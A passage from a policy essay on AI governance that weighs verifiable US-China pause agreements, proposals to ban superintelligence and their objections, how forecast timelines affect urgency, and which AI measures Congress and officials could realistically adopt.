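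Better equipment could also make an agreement last longer. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that both pause while their stock of chips keeps growing. If the country that is behind secretly starts again, the extra chips help it reach the frontier faster. In the paper's example, reaching the frontier takes 12 months at the start of the pause but only 5.7 months after two years. The other country then has less time to respond, so deterring a breach requires more monitoring. After about 19 months, the monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring could extend the agreement to nearly 32 months, while doubling it would leave no point in starting. The numbers are illustrative, but even 32 months is about half as long as the five-year pause that the AI Futures Project has proposed for the United States and China.

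The main objection is that neither government may want an agreement. Trump sees little point in one while America is ahead, and The Straits Times reports that Beijing objects to measures that could stop it from catching up. If they never agree, much of the research on verification will have no international use. It could still help with domestic rules, since American regulators also have to check what companies are training. And governments sometimes reject an agreement because they can't check compliance. In November, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint study by American and Chinese researchers, examined the options and concluded that practical arrangements needed more research, testing and contact with officials.

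Baker and colleagues add that a badly designed system could leak secrets, hold back innovation or concentrate power in the hands of whoever ran it. Those risks are a reason to develop it slowly and in public view, which is easier if the work starts before a crisis.

### Prohibiting superintelligence

Miotti thinks the measures above leave the main danger in place. He argues that nobody knows how to control AI far more capable than people, and that a slower route to superintelligence leads to the same outcome. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, he proposes that the United States and other countries outlaw the development of superintelligence at home, then make agreements with one another and deter anyone who does not join. Other AI development would continue.

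He believes a ban is enforceable because so few companies can supply what frontier AI needs. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced chips, on machines that only ASML in the Netherlands builds, and Nvidia designs most of the leading chips. The data centres use as much power as small cities, and researchers have followed the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates with freely available satellite images. Countries could use sanctions, export controls and shared intelligence against a government that broke the ban.

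Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urges governments to act before there is another warning shot. He argues that building superintelligence may take fewer resources as algorithms improve and chips become more efficient, and he thinks monitoring could become impossible within a few years.

This claim is less secure than the rest of his case about supply. Harack and colleagues deliberately assumed that companies would learn to train models across many small data centres and that algorithms would improve fast, but still thought countries could verify rules on data centres after a few years of work. If they are right, governments have longer than Miotti fears. Scher and Thiergart are closer to Miotti's view, warning that several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could jointly carry out a large training run. Both possibilities favour starting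 to track chips now, while people still know where most of them are.

The idea has gained some political support. On 8 September, Alex Sobel, a British MP, introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. By October, more than 70 MPs and peers had urged the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, to support such a law, according to The Jakarta Post's *AI regulation is becoming a question of national security* (2026). That is a small minority of Parliament, and a British ban would not apply to work that the leading American companies do in the United States.

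Raus objects that nobody has a technical, scientific or legal definition of superintelligence, so a ban would in practice stop models from improving at all. He is right that legislators can't base a law on a test that a model fails only once it is already too powerful. They would have to restrict something earlier, such as very large training runs or AI that develops its successor without people. Any such restriction will cover some harmless work and miss some dangerous work.

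*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would restrict research into better algorithms as well as computing power, because better algorithms let people do more with fewer chips. It estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to such research, which would make them easier to monitor. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways of checking compliance. Monitoring scientists' work would be a serious intrusion even if it affected only a few thousand of them.

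*The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, a reply to Miotti in Persuasion, argues that a ban could block the tools people need against other disasters. The same AI that helps someone design a deadly virus might help others design a vaccine against all such viruses. This objection is strong against a halt to all frontier development, but weaker against Miotti's proposal, which would allow specialised systems for biology. However, nobody knows how much a general model slightly above the permitted limit would add to them.

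Rivalry with China is the hardest problem. Mint gives the common view that a pause might be possible but could not last, because the United States and China are each desperately afraid of falling behind. Each country may suspect the other of cheating, and good verification would help with that. But each may also simply want to win, which inspections can't change. Hunt, in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, argues that neither country gains if it loses control of its own military systems. This argument can only sway the two countries if their leaders believe it, and Trump still treats AI as a race to be won.

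If the United States were the only country to ban superintelligence, it would lose some of its lead and might not prevent the danger. Miotti accepts this, which is why he pairs a domestic ban with deterrence abroad. He draws a comparison with nuclear weapons, which no country has used in war since 1945. The comparison is only partly encouraging, because nine countries have nuclear weapons, and a ban on superintelligence would have to prevent anyone from building it even once.

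Treaties also take time. In 1961 the UN General Assembly called for an agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, and the treaty came into force in 1970. Governments can move faster when they are frightened, as they did when they agreed on a nuclear test ban less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis. But they had been negotiating over nuclear tests since 1958, and there is no comparable history of negotiation over superintelligence.

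A government can repeal a ban on superintelligence, but supporters of a ban want it to be hard to lift. The October 2025 call for a prohibition required scientific agreement and public support before it could be lifted. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who signed the call, said it was not a ban in the usual sense, only a demand for adequate safety measures, according to Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'*. The draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute suggests keeping the restrictions until alignment researchers have had years of success. It is unclear how they could show that their methods work on systems much more capable than any they are allowed to build. A temporary prohibition could therefore last indefinitely, even if the danger had passed.

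### Short and long forecasts

If the Forecasting Research Institute's median forecast of 2050 is right, many of these steps are worth taking but few are very urgent. Today's model weights will be worthless by then, and engineers can develop verification equipment in the 2030s. Incident reporting is still urgent because people can't go back and record the failures of 2027. Defences against attacks that AI already makes easier are also still urgent, and technical staff would immediately help regulators deal with ordinary products.

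If powerful AI arrives around 2033, as the median forecast on Metaculus suggests, verification equipment and security for model weights also become urgent, because both take years and people would have to start soon to finish in time. The same is true of alignment research that goes in stages. This argument requires a fair chance that governments or companies will one day want to slow down and find that they can't, but it doesn't require believing that AI will probably kill everyone.

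The case for a pause now depends much more on when superintelligence will arrive. A year without new frontier models would deprive people of roughly the same improvements in medicine and software whether superintelligence is two years away or thirty, but it would add much more safety if it is two years away. Christiano's estimate of a 1 in 3 chance of superintelligence within a year would justify considerable sacrifices, while the median expert's forecast would not. If superintelligence is far off, a narrow ban on it would sacrifice little, since nobody could build it anyway, but only if legislators find a definition that doesn't also stop ordinary progress.

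Very short forecasts again change which steps are urgent. If only 12 to 18 months are left, new chips and new agencies will come too late, but a company can still admit evaluators, protect staff who speak out and stop a training run.

### What the new Congress could pass

Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari wants lawmakers to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, and says this can't wait until 2027, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Either measure is very unlikely to become law while Trump opposes them, because he can veto bills. Smaller measures are more likely to pass. Ending Senate debate on a bill takes 60 votes, so if all 56 Democrats vote together, they need only four Republicans.

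Wiblin thinks some measures might win 70 to 90 Senate votes, which would be enough to override a veto there. He expects wide support for making companies secure their weights before they train more powerful models, and for tighter controls on chip exports and smuggling. He is less sure about whistleblower protection, mandatory incident reports and "kill switches".

Other measures could go into bills that a president can hardly refuse to sign, such as the annual defence bill. Wiblin would use one such bill to fund CAISI properly. Senators can also delay or reject nominees for AI-related posts, and committees can hold hearings, which no president can veto. At these hearings, Wiblin wants company staff to answer under oath which models they are training, how much computing power they use and whether they have left embarrassing safety tests unpublished.

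These match the less disputed candidates fairly well, but Wiblin doesn't think they are enough. He wants companies to slow down while models are near human level, and he expects Congress to support that only after another shock. He predicts that "ban superintelligence" will then become the slogan and that the public will be angry enough to welcome interference with AI companies. He also expects many of the legislators to know little about AI.

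If he is right, even opponents of a ban have a reason to work on its definition now. Congress might pass whatever text was available, and a carelessly written one could stop medical research or fail to cover the dangerous systems. Drafting takes few resources, and nobody has to enact the draft if the incident never happens.

### What officials can use

Advocates often respond to slow governments by sounding more alarmed. Seifert thinks this usually fails, in *Most policymakers cannot feel a higher sense of urgency*. Officials constantly hear experts warn of disaster unless governments act within two to four years, and most of the causes look equally serious and complicated to them. They rely on the two to five colleagues they trust most, or on a team of perhaps 15 to 50 people. A team that changed direction whenever an outsider brought a frightening forecast wouldn't last long.

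He argues that many officials are already worried, but clear ideas about the threat and what to do are scarce. They can use help with the next thing they need approved, perhaps by next week, and an international treaty is far too large for that. An adviser has to understand the official's own problem first, which takes patience.

Seifert offers this as his own experience and gives no data. Alarm clearly moved legislators after the summer of 2026, which seems to count against him. But he also says that most institutions change only after a harsh shock, and the attack on Hugging Face was one. Even after that shock, members of Congress needed bills to introduce.

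The useful next step differs from one official to another. A Senate aide working on the defence bill might need a paragraph that funds 50 more testers at CAISI, with a cost estimate. Someone who enforces chip exports might need a way to confirm where a shipment went, which would later help inspectors too. Neither has to accept a forecast of extinction first. An adviser can take years to earn the trust needed to join such conversations, so anyone who hopes to be consulted in the next crisis has to start well before it.
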